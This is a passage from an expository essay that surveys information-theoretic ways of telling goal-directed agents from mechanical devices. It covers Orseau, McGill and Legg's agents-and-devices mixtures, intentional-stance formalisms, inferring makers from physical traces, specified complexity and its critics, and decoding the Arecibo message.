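where l(S) is the length of the raw data in bits and Z(S) their length after compression by a standard program such as gzip. They reason that any strategy leaves some pattern in the behaviour and that any pattern makes the data more compressible, so only a completely random sequence could conceal a goal.

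Compressible behaviour is not necessarily goal-directed, because many patterns have nothing to do with goals. Recording a digital clock once a minute for a week gives 10,080 readings, which gzip will reduce to a small fraction of their length because each day repeats the one before. A measure of goal-directedness based only on compressibility would therefore rank the clock above most animals.

Biehl and Polani avoid the conclusion by also requiring apparent actions. An observer sees an apparent action when the same observation, with the observer's memory in the same state, leads to different results. This suggests a hidden mechanism behind the difference. They measure apparent actions by the conditional entropy of the next observation given the present observation and the observer's memory, which is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the next observation. A ball in flight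 compresses very well but shows no apparent actions to anyone who remembers its previous position, because two successive positions determine the rest of its path. A particle in Brownian motion shows many apparent actions but hardly compresses. A thief trying one combination after another on a safe meets both conditions, since he starts from the same position each time but never enters the same combination twice.

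A working clock shows no apparent actions, because 12:05 always follows 12:04. A worn clock that sometimes sticks for a minute does show them, and its readings still compress extremely well, so it meets both conditions without having a goal. The opposite error, missing a goal that exists, can happen with the thief. If a safe has 1,000 combinations and he tries them all in random order, an ideal code that exploits the lack of repeats would save about 1,400 bits out of 10,000. Gzip saves space by pointing back to earlier strings and giving common symbols short codes, so it can't exploit the lack of repeats and would miss the one pattern that makes the thief look purposeful.

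### The view that agents are incompressible

Azadi (2025) takes the opposite view in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, arguing that genuine autonomy implies unpredictability. On this account, some questions about an autonomous system's future behaviour are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them in every case, and an outside observer has no faster method than to simulate the system step by step. Kapelko (2026) draws on this in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, arguing that we don't consider something an agent if a short formula describes what it does, and that the Kolmogorov complexity of an agent's history must grow in proportion to time.

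The proposal excludes clocks, which is intuitively appealing. But a series of coin tosses also satisfies the growth condition, so incompressibility alone is no better a test than compressibility alone. Azadi's formal definition also conflates program length with running time, which are separate in the Game of Life. It calls a process irreducible if, for almost all inputs, the shortest program that turns the input into the output is about as long as the number of steps the process takes. A fixed 1,000-bit program that runs for a million steps can't meet this condition, because the program itself turns the input into the output and is only 1,000 bits long. Yet such a computation can still be slow and impossible to shortcut.

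Kapelko notices that the incompressibility criterion conflicts with another common idea, that agents are optimisers. An ideal optimiser always does the best thing, so anyone who knows its goal can predict it, and by this criterion it isn't an agent. Kapelko responds by identifying the agent with its accumulated experience. To predict it, an observer then needs a record of everything it has been through as well as the formula it optimises. Kapelko concedes that this definition has rather weak formal grounds, but the remark about experience points to a better way to state the problem.

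A dog chasing a fly runs along a very irregular path, so a compressor given only the dog's positions can shorten the record very little. If the compressor also has the fly's positions, the hypothesis that the dog wants the fly predicts most of the path, because the irregularity came from the fly. The relevant comparison is therefore whether a goal or a direct rule describes a system's outputs, given its inputs, in fewer bits.

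### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and treat the physical and intentional stances as two classes of hypotheses about the same record. They assume a clearly identified system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. An observer who has only the brightness of every point on a screen does not start with such a system.

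In their informal examples, physics describes a falling stone more simply than a goal does, because someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why its path is a parabola. For a thermostat, the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a neural network that plays well by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. Describing this network as a mechanism means listing a very large number of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. A system can therefore count as an agent even if it only reacts internally.

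A device, in their formalism, is any function that takes the history of inputs and outputs and returns a probability for each possible next output. The device mixture M_d averages over a whole class of such functions, each with a prior weight w_d:

M_d(outputs | inputs) = Σ w_d · d(outputs | inputs).

Agents need an extra step, because a goal by itself does not assign probabilities to actions. Orseau and colleagues take a goal u, together with a model of the environment, and calculate which actions are best for reaching it. They then suppose that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since the observer doesn't know how error-prone the agent is, they average over all error rates from 0 to 1, giving them equal weight. If there are four possible actions and only one is best at each step, an agent that makes r right moves and w wrong ones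 in T steps receives the probability

1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, r) · 3^w],

where C(T, r) is the number of ways to choose which r of the T moves were right. The agent mixture M_g is the weighted average of these probabilities over all the goals under consideration.

The two mixtures each receive a prior probability of one half, so Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues call this a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's classes and weights. It compares averages over classes rather than the best agent with the best device. A single goal that fits the behaviour very well therefore gets only part of its class's prior weight, and the rest is spread over all the goals that don't.

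### Ten steps towards a goal

Suppose a system can move in four directions and has four possible goals. It takes ten steps in the same direction, in circumstances that a device can't tell apart, and each step is the single best action for exactly one of the goals. For that goal, r is 10 and w is 0, so the formula gives 1/11. Laplace's rule of succession gives the same figure. A forecaster who doesn't know the error rate gives the first right move a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, and so on up to 10/11 for the tenth, and the product is 1/11. The goal has a prior weight of 1/4, and the other three goals add almost nothing, so M_g is about 1/44.

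A forecaster who uses the device mixture starts with four equally likely directions. She gives the first step a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6, and so on up to 10/13 for the tenth. Multiplied together, these give the ten steps a probability of 1/286. The odds in favour of an agent are therefore 286 to 44, or 6.5 to 1, and the posterior probability of an agent is 0.87. The agent description takes 5.5 bits and the device description takes 8.2.

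The lead depends on nearly everything in the set-up. With 26 equally weighted goals instead of four, M_g would also be 1/286 and the odds would be even. If two of the ten steps had been mistakes in the same direction, the odds would favour the device by about 1.4 to 1, because a device hypothesis can adjust to the mistake the system tends to make and the agent hypothesis can't.

The result also depends on how the device class models errors. Its forecaster has to learn the probabilities of all four directions, whereas the agent forecaster has to learn only one error rate. If the device class instead consisted of four rules such as "always go up", each with a single unknown error rate, it would give the ten steps a probability of about 1/44, the same as the agent class, and the evidence for a goal would disappear. That seems right for ten identical moves, since "always go up" is about as simple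 as a rule can be.

The evidence for a goal is much stronger when the steps come from different contexts. If five of the ten steps occurred in one context and five in another, the device mixture would have to learn two rules from scratch, and its probability would fall to 1/3,136. The agent mixture would still give 1/44, so the odds would rise to 71 to 1. If every step occurred in a different context, the device mixture could do no better than chance, and the odds would be nearly 24,000 to 1. This illustrates Bennett's point about food-seeking. A goal saves bits when it covers responses to many circumstances that would otherwise need separate rules.

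### The triangle and the balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a simulated grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). An experimenter moved a triangle about the grid, and the program compared the two mixtures. The agent class contained four goals, one for each balloon. A device could respond only to its own last move and the kind of cell in front of it (a wall, empty space or one of the four balloons). There are 24 such contexts with four possible moves in each, which gives about 280 trillion deterministic rules.

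The results below are code lengths in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, and a description that is 2.3 nats shorter than another is favoured by odds of ten to one.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, 19.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, 6.9 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, 11.5 |
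| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device, 25.5 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, 2.5 |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, 34.2 |
| Changing goals, without the switching prior | 64.49 | 92.14 | device, 27.7 |

(For wall-following, the posterior that the paper prints implies a lead of only 17.24 nats, which doesn't match its own likelihoods. The verdict is the same either way.)

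The direct route gives odds of more than 900 to 1 for an agent. The roundabout route gives nearly 100,000 to 1, although the triangle took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, so an agent hypothesis doesn't require the agent to be very good at what it does. A longer path provides more evidence, and the blue balloon is hard to reach by reacting to the cell in front, so describing the path by its goal saves bits even with a high error rate.

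The random path is harder to interpret. Encoding it with equal probabilities for the four moves takes 1.39 nats per step, or 138.6 for 100 steps. Both mixtures did worse than this, so by Dennett's criterion neither captures a pattern. The method still assigns a 92 per cent probability to a device, because it allows only devices and agents as sources of a path. To judge whether either explanation is any good, an observer has to compare both with the raw data as well as with each other.

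When the triangle set off for one balloon and then changed to another, whether it was classified as an agent or a device depended on whether the agent class allowed goals to change. Orseau and colleagues added a switching prior, under which the agent changes its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). This prior adds little to the description length if the goal never changes, and here it shortened the agent description by about 62 nats, enough to reverse the result. They did not let devices change their rule partway through a path. The addition is reasonable, since people change their minds, but it shows that a path can be attributed to a device simply because nobody has yet thought of the right kind of agent.

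The same qualification applies to the path along the walls. Orseau and colleagues remark that an observer might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that the temptation goes away given the simple rule of turning when there is a wall in front. They may be right, but avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals, so the calculation didn't compare it with the rule. All the tests used one hand-built domain, four given goals and paths that an experimenter had chosen to illustrate the categories. They show that the arithmetic gives sensible answers when someone has picked suitable classes, but they provide no evidence about animals, people or programs whose goals the observer doesn't know in advance.

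### A device that plans

Orseau and colleagues consider making the method general by replacing the hand-built classes with universal ones. The device mixture would contain every computable rule and the agent mixture every computable goal, both weighted by the universal prior. The dominance bound implies that this device mixture would predict almost as well as any computable rule. Those rules include "find the best action for this goal and take it", so the device mixture would also predict agents well, making them harder to distinguish from devices.

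Suppose that a program of c bits can take any goal as input, plan for it in the given environment, and return the agent's action probabilities. Orseau and colleagues call it an interpreter for agents. For every goal u with a description of ℓ(u) bits, the device class then contains a program of about c + ℓ(u) bits that behaves in exactly the same way, and adding up over all goals gives

M_d ≥ 2^−c · M_g.

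The odds for an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the record and however perfectly the system pursues its goal. If c is 20, the limit is about a million to one. If c is 3, it is 8 to 1. At first the agent description may gain with every observation. As evidence accumulates, the device mixture's weight shifts to the programs that contain the planner, the two mixtures come to make the same predictions, and the gain per observation falls to zero.

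This complicates the argument that minds might be simple. If they are, agent hypotheses are short, but so is the interpreter, which lowers the limit on the agent class's advantage. In a language with a built-in instruction for agents, c would be close to zero and the two classes would give almost the same probabilities.

The calculation was meant to show when the goal-based description is better, but it can't do so if the device class it is compared with includes every goal-based description. The odds of 24,000 to 1 in the example with ten contexts arise because the device class had no planner in it. They measure how hard it is for a system without a planner to imitate one. The problem remains even if, as one might reply, a device that plans for a goal is simply an agent. Dennett could accept that reply, since for him the stances are different ways of describing one system.

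### Charging for computing time

The universal prior ignores how long a program runs, so a device can contain a planner with little loss of prior weight. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest using the speed prior, introduced by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It gives less weight to programs that take a long time to produce their output, and unlike the universal prior it is computable. Under the speed prior, the time a device spends planning at every step lowers its weight.

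In a simple version of this idea, each doubling of a program's running time counts as one extra bit of length. A billion steps of planning add about 30 bits, and a trillion add about 40. The agent's lead then has no fixed limit, but it grows very slowly, by about ten bits each time the total amount of planning increases a thousandfold. This is closer to what Dennett had in mind when he compared choosing a chess move with calculating trillions of cells.

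Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy has a side effect. Their agent mixture includes the best actions for each goal in its definition, so it carries no penalty for the computation needed to find them. If devices are penalised for computation and agents aren't, and any device can be redescribed as an agent with a suitable goal, then everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest weighting each goal by 2^−2ℓ(u) instead of 2^−ℓ(u), so that a goal that takes 30 bits to describe counts as if it took 60.

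They do not derive the factor of two, and it penalises the wrong thing. "Win at Go" is a short goal that requires an enormous amount of planning, while a long list of errands may be easy to carry out. The doubled exponent penalises the errands heavily and the planning hardly at all. If agents were instead penalised for their computation at the same rate as devices, a planner would receive the same penalty whether described as an agent or as a device, up to the length of the interpreter, and the original limit would return. The speed prior separates agents from devices only if planning really does take less computation for an observer who takes the intentional stance.

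Human observers may find it more efficient to predict behaviour from a goal than from a mechanism, because people can often see at a glance what someone ought to do next without being able to say how they know. Orseau and colleagues write that the classification depends on how efficiently an observer can apply each stance, and they mention priors that reflect the observer's computational limits. With such priors, the rule for telling agents from devices would differ between observers rather than being universal. None of their experiments used the speed prior, so its effect on actual records is an open question.

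### Asking only for consistency

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether what happens inside a system is consistent with its having beliefs and a goal, without comparing this hypothesis with others. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must act to earn rewards while seeing only part of the state of its world. Biehl and Virgo model the system as a machine whose internal state changes with each input and determines its output. An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of some imagined world. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs always change as Bayes's rule requires when an input arrives. The machine counts as an agent under that interpretation if its outputs are also the best ones for some reward, given those beliefs.

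A machine can reason consistently about an imagined world that need not resemble the real one, just as a person can reason correctly from false premises. The test gives a yes or no answer for a given machine and problem. It requires full knowledge of the machine's internal dynamics, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption, so an observer who has only a record of behaviour can't apply it. It also requires exact Bayesian updating, which excludes machines that only approximate it.

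*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses only a system's external behaviour, but assumes that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. It combines goal and belief in a single object, a teleo-environment, which specifies how the system believes the world works and what counts as success. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed in it at least once.

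The beliefs we attribute to an agent from its behaviour depend on its goal. Suppose an agent either succeeds at its first step and moves to world X, or fails and moves to world Y. It can't tell which has happened, and X is the outcome nine times out of ten. In X, action A would bring another success, and in Y only action B would bring one. An agent that cares about succeeding at least once should always choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. It therefore acts as though it were certain of being in Y, even though Y is unlikely. For this reason, McGregor and colleagues find that the attributed beliefs must be updated on the assumption that success has not yet occurred, as well as on what the agent observes.

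Their main result is that every system has a consistent interpretation as an agent, even if only a trivial one, and that a behaviour is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. To prove that a given deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal, they imagine a world in which any departure from it makes success permanently impossible. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same device to control AIXI. On this interpretation, the clock shows 12:06 after 12:05 because it believes that showing anything else would make success impossible.

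McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents from their behaviour, and they name *Agents and Devices* as an approach that has to overcome it. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether this approach can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, since it assumes well-defined classes of each. They also acknowledge that their own framework can't be used to determine which attributions are better or more natural, and so leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect the missing part will come from the study of agents with limited resources.

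Description length can rank these explanations. The clock's teleo-environment has to specify everything the clock must do to avoid disaster, so describing it takes as many bits as the clock's own rule, plus a few more for the threat of disaster. The goal of reaching the magenta balloon is much shorter to describe than rules for getting there from every part of the grid. Contrived goals like the clock's don't arise if the observer considers only a short list of goals that nobody has tailored to the record, as in the gridworld. Several ordinary goals may still fit the same path.

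The theorem does limit the universal version of the method. If the agent class contains every computable goal, it contains one that reproduces each deterministic device's behaviour and is only a constant number of bits longer than the device's own rule. Provided that the agent mixture gives some weight to agents that never make mistakes, it can't fall behind the device mixture by more than a fixed number of bits, just as the interpreter keeps the device mixture from falling more than c bits behind. The odds between agent and device therefore stay within fixed limits for any deterministic system that a program can simulate, no matter how long the observer watches.

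## Inferring an absent agent from the traces it left

A hiker who finds a stack of stones in a wood has only the stack to compress, and no behaviour, because whoever built it, if anyone did, has gone. The hiker can still compare the lengths of two descriptions of the stack. One attributes it to natural processes such as rockfall, and the other to someone who made it for a purpose, perhaps to show where the path continues.

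A purpose leads to an object only through actions. Lopez-Brau (2023), in *The Social Representation of the Physical World*, therefore writes the probability of a trace t given a goal g as

P(t | g) = P(t | a) · P(a | g),

where a is the action that left the trace. The second factor is the probability that someone with that goal would act in that way, and the first is the probability that the action would leave this trace. An observer who can think of several possible actions adds up the products.

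Suppose that hikers build such stacks at one place in 200 along a trail, and that falling stones form them at one place in a million. Describing a stack as the work of hikers then takes 7.6 bits, and describing it as the result of falling stones takes 19.9, so the odds are 5,000 to 1 that somebody built it. At the foot of a cliff, where falling stones might form similar stacks at one place in 100, the odds would be 2 to 1 against a maker. The odds change only because the same stack has a shorter description under natural processes there.

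### Blocks in a box

*Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people are sensitive to this cost. Its 160 participants saw pictures of a cardboard box. Blocks could fall in through a funnel in the top, and a person could reach in through an opening in the side and move them. Each of the 34 pictures showed one, two or three blocks, lying or stacked under the funnel, near the middle of the box or at the far end. Participants rated how likely it was that a person had moved any of the blocks. Each participant saw either a short or a tall box, and learned from a video that the blocks were either light or heavy.

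The researchers compared these ratings with scores from a model that includes no person. A physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects in video games, drops the blocks through the funnel 10,000 times. After each drop, the model finds the closest pairing between the simulated blocks and those in the picture, and scores how close it is. It tolerates sizeable horizontal differences but almost no vertical ones, so a block on top of another never counts as a match for one beside it. The average score represents how easily the scene could have come about without interference.

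The model's predictions correlated with the participants' average ratings at r = 0.86 overall, and between 0.83 and 0.89 within each of the four conditions. People thought a stack directly under the funnel was more natural if the blocks were heavy, since light blocks tend to bounce apart, and that blocks far from the funnel were more natural if the box was tall. Both effects were small, possibly because each participant saw only one combination of weight and height. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suspect that some of the model's errors come from its tolerance for poor matches.

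A model without a maker does so well because the same hypothetical person could reach into the same box in every picture, and nobody told the participants what that person wanted. The scene's description length under "someone did this" therefore varied little, and nearly all the differences came from its description length under natural causes. In a wood, the description length under "someone did this" varies too, because people have reasons to build cairns and few reasons to scatter pebbles in one particular irregular pattern. Lopez-Brau and colleagues expect that, if people always consider what an agent would be likely and able to do, a model that does the same will predict their judgments better.

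An observer may know that human makers are slightly clumsy. In two experiments with 200 participants each, Lopez-Brau asked people to search for a slightly crooked tower of blocks among straight ones, or a straight tower among crooked ones. They found the crooked towers faster (0.83 seconds against 0.90 in the first experiment) and more accurately, with a sensitivity score of 2.94 against 2.29. When he separated the blocks so that they no longer formed towers, the advantage in accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27. He interprets this as evidence that vision gives priority to the small errors people leave behind. However, the participants never judged who had made the towers, and a crooked object among straight ones may be easy to spot for other reasons, which would explain why some advantage remained. If he is right, people don't simply equate order with makers, because a person is more likely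 to build the slightly crooked tower even though a perfectly straight one has a shorter description.

Once an observer has accepted that someone was there, the same calculation can reconstruct what they did. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, by Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, models how people infer an unseen agent's mental states from physical evidence. In one task, participants saw a plan of a room with a single pile of cookie crumbs, and inferred which entrance the agent had used and where it was going. Their answers closely matched the model's. They could also tell from two piles whether one agent or two had been there, though they found this harder.

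### Gophers and traps

Recognising artefacts is useful if some of them are dangerous. Hom, Maina-Kilaas and colleagues (2021), in *The Gopher's Gambit*, simulated gophers that encounter a series of chambers containing food. Each chamber is a grid of twelve cells, three of which form a path from the door to the food. The other nine can each hold any of 91 pieces (bare floor, or a wire or laser gun of various widths and orientations), so there are about 4 × 10^17 possible chambers. If wires connect the door to a gun, entering can set it off. Some chambers are traps that people designed to kill gophers. The rest are random, and killed a gopher only 1.9 per cent of the time.

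Some of the gophers can perceive intention, in the researchers' phrase. Such a gopher counts how many neighbouring pieces fit together, in width and direction, for each piece that isn't floor. It then works out how rarely a random chamber fits together at least as well, and concludes that the chamber is a trap if the result is too surprising. The threshold of 13.29 bits guarantees at most one false alarm in 10,000 random chambers. In practice there were 17 false alarms in 20 million, and the test detected all 63 designed traps. The designers had tried only to make the traps work, not to make the pieces fit neatly.

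A gopher with this ability avoids anything it takes for a trap unless it would otherwise starve. Ordinary gophers enter a chamber with a probability of at least 0.8, which rises with hunger. When one chamber in five was a trap, just over 11 per cent of the perceptive gophers survived a series of fifty chambers, compared with 0.4 per cent of the ordinary ones. Guns killed 43.6 per cent of the perceptive gophers and 72.7 per cent of the ordinary ones. Because the perceptive gophers passed up so much food, more of them starved (45.3 per cent, compared with 26.9 per cent of the ordinary ones).

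To check whether the perceptive gophers lived longer merely because they were more timid, Hom and colleagues added a cautious gopher that rejected as many chambers but chose them at random. It did worse than the perceptive gopher whenever there were both traps and random chambers, so the benefit came from telling the two apart.

The test works this well because the gophers' world is so simple. The perceptive gopher considers only the hypothesis that the chamber is random, and infers a trap when it rejects that hypothesis. The inference is safe in this world because, with one trap in five chambers and fewer than one false alarm in a million, the odds that a rejected chamber is a trap are nearly 300,000 to 1. If one in a hundred of the other chambers came from a harmless process that also makes pieces fit together, as crystal growth does, the odds would fall to 25 to 1, but the gopher's calculation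 of surprise would stay the same.

### Algorithmic specified complexity

Hom and colleagues took their test from work on specified complexity, an idea that the mathematician William Dembski developed as a general way to detect design. Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things point to an intelligent cause. Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2014), in *Algorithmic Specified Complexity*, define a version of it in terms of program length:

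A(X, C, p) = −log₂ p(X) − K(X | C).

Here p is a chance hypothesis about how the object X arose, and the context C is background knowledge that a program may use to describe X. The first term is the code length of X under p, and the second is the conditional complexity of X given C. An object scores highly if it is improbable under p but easy to describe given C.

Their clearest example is poker. There are 2,598,960 possible hands, so under a fair deal each has a code length of 21.3 bits. An alternative description names one of ten types of hand, which takes 3.3 bits, and then specifies the hand within that type. There are only four royal flushes, so specifying one takes another 2 bits, and a royal flush scores 21.3 − 5.3 = 16 bits. A hand with a single pair scores zero, because there are more than a million such hands and naming the type saves nothing. These figures leave out the length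 of the program that interprets the description. Ewert and colleagues treat this length as an unknown constant, but it could easily exceed 16 bits.

Ewert and colleagues have shown that high scores are rare if the chance hypothesis is true. An object that scores α bits or more has a probability of at most 2^−α times 2^−K(X | C). The terms 2^−K(X | C) sum to at most 1 by the Kraft inequality, so all such objects together have a probability of at most 2^−α. A score of 16 bits or more should turn up in at most one fair deal in 65,000.

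A fair dealer produces a royal flush about once in 650,000 hands. If cheats arrange a royal flush once in every ten million hands, an observer who sees one should think luck about 15 times more likely than cheating. The formula therefore doesn't establish that the odds of cheating are 65,000 to 1. It has no term for how often people cheat or what hands they would choose, so it can provide evidence against a fair deal but can't be used to assess whether someone cheated.

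Ewert and colleagues accept part of this, writing that their measure "only serves to measure the plausibility of the random model". They score the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" under several chance hypotheses. If coin tosses chose each bit of its computer encoding, it scores about 1,160 bits. If someone drew letters at random, and the context is the Oxford English Dictionary, it scores 25 bits. They say that drawing whole words at random would account for all of the specification.

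### The natural process that nobody thought of

The main criticism of this approach predates the formula. In *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, Elsberry and Shallit (2009) object that Dembski's earlier procedure makes design the default explanation. In that procedure, an investigator lists the relevant explanations based on chance and natural law, rejects each as too improbable, and concludes that the event was designed. If the true cause is a natural process that nobody has thought of, or one whose probability nobody can calculate, the procedure will attribute its products to a designer.

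Elsberry and Shallit discuss Dembski's example of Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey election official who put the Democrats at the top of the ballot in 40 of 41 elections. A fair coin would favor the Democrats at least this often about once in 52 billion attempts. Elsberry and Shallit agree that we should reject the fair coin, but point out that several explanations remain, including that Caputo used a two-headed coin by mistake. They add that a record with the same pattern of one exception in 41 entries could describe days without a major earthquake in California. Given the same chance hypothesis and context, algorithmic specified complexity gives both records the same score. We suspect Caputo because we know that he was a Democrat and could choose the order, and the record contains neither fact.

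A short description may even be evidence against an agent. Elsberry and Shallit argue that if specified complexity detects anything, it detects the output of simple computations, which nature can perform. Prime numbers, often used in fiction as a sign of intelligence, arise in simple models of predators and prey. Copying also shortens descriptions. According to *Algorithmic Specified Complexity Part I*, an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future, a single snowflake scores almost nothing but two identical snowflakes score highly, since the second needs hardly any further description. A fossil shell and the mould it leaves in the rock also score highly together, though nobody designed them to match.

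Natural selection matters most here because Dembski applies his argument to living things. Ewert and colleagues start from an estimate that as few as one protein sequence in 10^77 folds into a stable shape, and calculate that a folding protein scores about 256 bits, minus some smaller terms. That score is strong evidence against a process that picks every sequence with equal probability. But evolution modifies sequences that already work and keeps the successful variants, and they acknowledge that it doesn't choose uniformly. They have no figure for the probability that evolution would produce such a protein, so the 256 bits are not evidence about whether proteins evolved.

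Ewert and colleagues mainly reply that a short description doesn't guarantee an easy natural route to the object. A program that finds a stable building by testing every possible design may be short but would take an astronomical time to run. If nature can't carry out the computation, they argue, there is no reason to attribute the result to a natural law. They are right that a briefly describable object isn't necessarily easy to produce, but it could still have a quick natural route, because a slow program for producing something doesn't rule out faster ones. They also say that right angles are very compressible yet not typical of nature, but right angles are common in salt crystals. A designer would face the same enormous search, so running time favours design only if we know something about how the designer avoids that search.

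They have a better answer to the objection that the context is subjective. Arabic looks like scribble to someone who can't read it, and they argue that a measure of information should reflect this. They require the context to be independent of the object, so that an investigator can't choose a context that already contains the object. Description length can enforce this more exactly by including the bits needed to specify the chosen context. Someone who tries 1,000 equally plausible contexts and reports the best score should subtract about 10 bits from it.

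The philosophical essay *Order, Organization, and Randomness* calls the measure "mathematically hybrid" because it combines a probability with a program length. This seems the least serious of the objections, since both terms are code lengths and their difference is the logarithm of the odds between the chance hypothesis and a very broad alternative that favours brief descriptions. A more serious problem is that this alternative includes natural regularities as well as designed ones. Eric Holloway, who suggested the approach to Ewert and colleagues, describes p as the distribution "we think generated X", so the calculation leaves out everything we haven't thought of.

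Elsberry and Shallit conclude that we have to weigh hypotheses about designers alongside other hypotheses. Astronomers did this in 1967, when Jocelyn Bell found a radio source that pulsed every 1.337 seconds. Her team considered an intelligent origin and named the source LGM-1, for "little green men". The source didn't show the parallax expected of a nearby object, which ruled out a transmitter on Earth. After similar sources were found in other directions, an intelligent origin would have required several civilisations to be signalling in the same way. Astronomers now accept that the source is a spinning neutron star. (A designer hypothesis that assumes nothing about the designer would not explain the pulses.)

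### Messages that look like noise

The opposite error is to miss a real message. If a receiver can find a regularity that shortens a signal by 100 bits, the sender could have used it to transmit 100 fewer bits. A sender who compresses the message fully therefore leaves no regularity to find, and the signal looks random to anyone without the code. Guessing at codes doesn't help, because some code will turn any given string into a sonnet. A code contrived for that purpose takes about as many bits to describe as the sonnet does.

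A signal can look random even if a short program can generate it. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (Zenil, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the digits of π. A few lines of code can generate them, but if the digits are as evenly distributed as mathematicians believe, no compressor with a fixed, finite memory can shorten them. Recognising π would not prove that someone had sent it either, since purely mechanical processes can approximate the number.

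Senders who want strangers to understand them have to leave some redundancy in their messages. In 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico transmitted 1,679 bits that form a picture when arranged in 73 rows of 23. As a hint, the length was the product of two primes, 23 and 73. Zenil and colleagues tried to recover the width without using this hint. They arranged the stream in rows of every possible width and estimated the complexity of each arrangement, mainly by dividing it into blocks of 4 by 4 dots and looking up each block in a table based on the outputs of small Turing machines. Most widths scramble the picture and give high estimates, but at the correct width neighbouring dots line up and the estimate drops sharply.

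The drop was still just visible after the researchers altered about 1.5 per cent of the dots, but disappeared with more noise. Turning every dot into a square of 36 identical dots made the method far more robust to noise. A receiver who doesn't know the picture's width can't enlarge it this way, so the sender would also have to supply that redundancy.

Zenil and colleagues then tested 102 photographs and other images from a standard collection, all enlarged in the same way. The correct dimensions had the lowest estimated complexity in 80 per cent of cases. A decision tree that also used two other measures separated all the correct dimensions from the wrong ones, but the researchers fitted it to these same images and warn against applying it to others.

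Zenil and colleagues call the method agnostic because the receiver doesn't need to know how the sender encoded the message. However, the message must be compressible and the sender must not be trying to mislead, which excludes efficient codes and deliberate concealment. The theoretical companion paper, *Non-Random Data Encodes its Geometric and Topological Dimensions* (2024), extends the claim from pictures to non-random data in spaces with any number of dimensions. Zenil and colleagues say the method is asymptotically independent of the computational model, but a 1,679-bit message is short enough for the choice of machine used to build the table to affect the result.

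Finding the width is also far from enough to understand the picture, which shows a human figure and the telescope in a style that depends on human vision. A clear drop in complexity doesn't imply a sender, either. Hourly temperatures from a weather station, written as one long stream, would show the same kind of drop when arranged in rows of 24, because the Earth turns once a day.

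## Finding agents in a world without marked boundaries

A receiver who has found the right width for the Arecibo picture still has to find the human figure in it, because nothing in the 1,679 bits marks which dots belong to the person and which to the telescope. An observer with a model of a whole world has the same problem on a larger scale. The model may give the correct state of every particle at every moment without identifying which particles, if any, make up an agent.

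*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the easy case with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so his inputs and outputs are clear. A thermostat's boundary is harder to identify. It could enclose only the switch, the switch and the heater, or the whole house, and each choice changes what counts as the thermostat's action.

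Specifying where an agent is also takes bits. A grid of 30 by 30 cells contains 216,225 rectangular blocks, so pointing to one of them takes 17.7 bits. If an agent can be any set of cells, pointing to it takes 900 bits, as many as listing the state of the entire grid. With so many candidates, some will look purposeful by chance. An observer who checks them all and reports the most purposeful one must therefore subtract the bits needed to locate it from the bits that its goal saves.

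### Every set of cells as a candidate

Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Formal versions of it usually start from a list of individuals and what each of them wants. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, tries to do without the list. His world consists of cells, each in one of finitely many states, and a rule that turns each state of the world into the next. The Game of Life is an example. A candidate agent, which he calls a structure, is any finite set of cells together with their states at one time step. A utility function u assigns a number to every possible history of the world. The probability that u is the structure's goal is

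P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i),

where str@i is the event that the structure exists at step i. The time step is part of the data because otherwise identical structures at different times would have to share one goal, and neither could care about its own future in particular.

Oesterheld admits that it's hard to say what this probability means, since a purely physical world contains the structure and no separate intention. He therefore treats "u is the structure's goal" as equivalent to "someone who wanted to maximise u chose the structure". P(str@i | u) is then the probability that an approximately rational chooser with that goal would pick this structure for this place and time. For P(u) he suggests Solomonoff's prior, which favours utility functions with short descriptions. P(str@i) is the sum of P(str@i | u) · P(u) over all utility functions.

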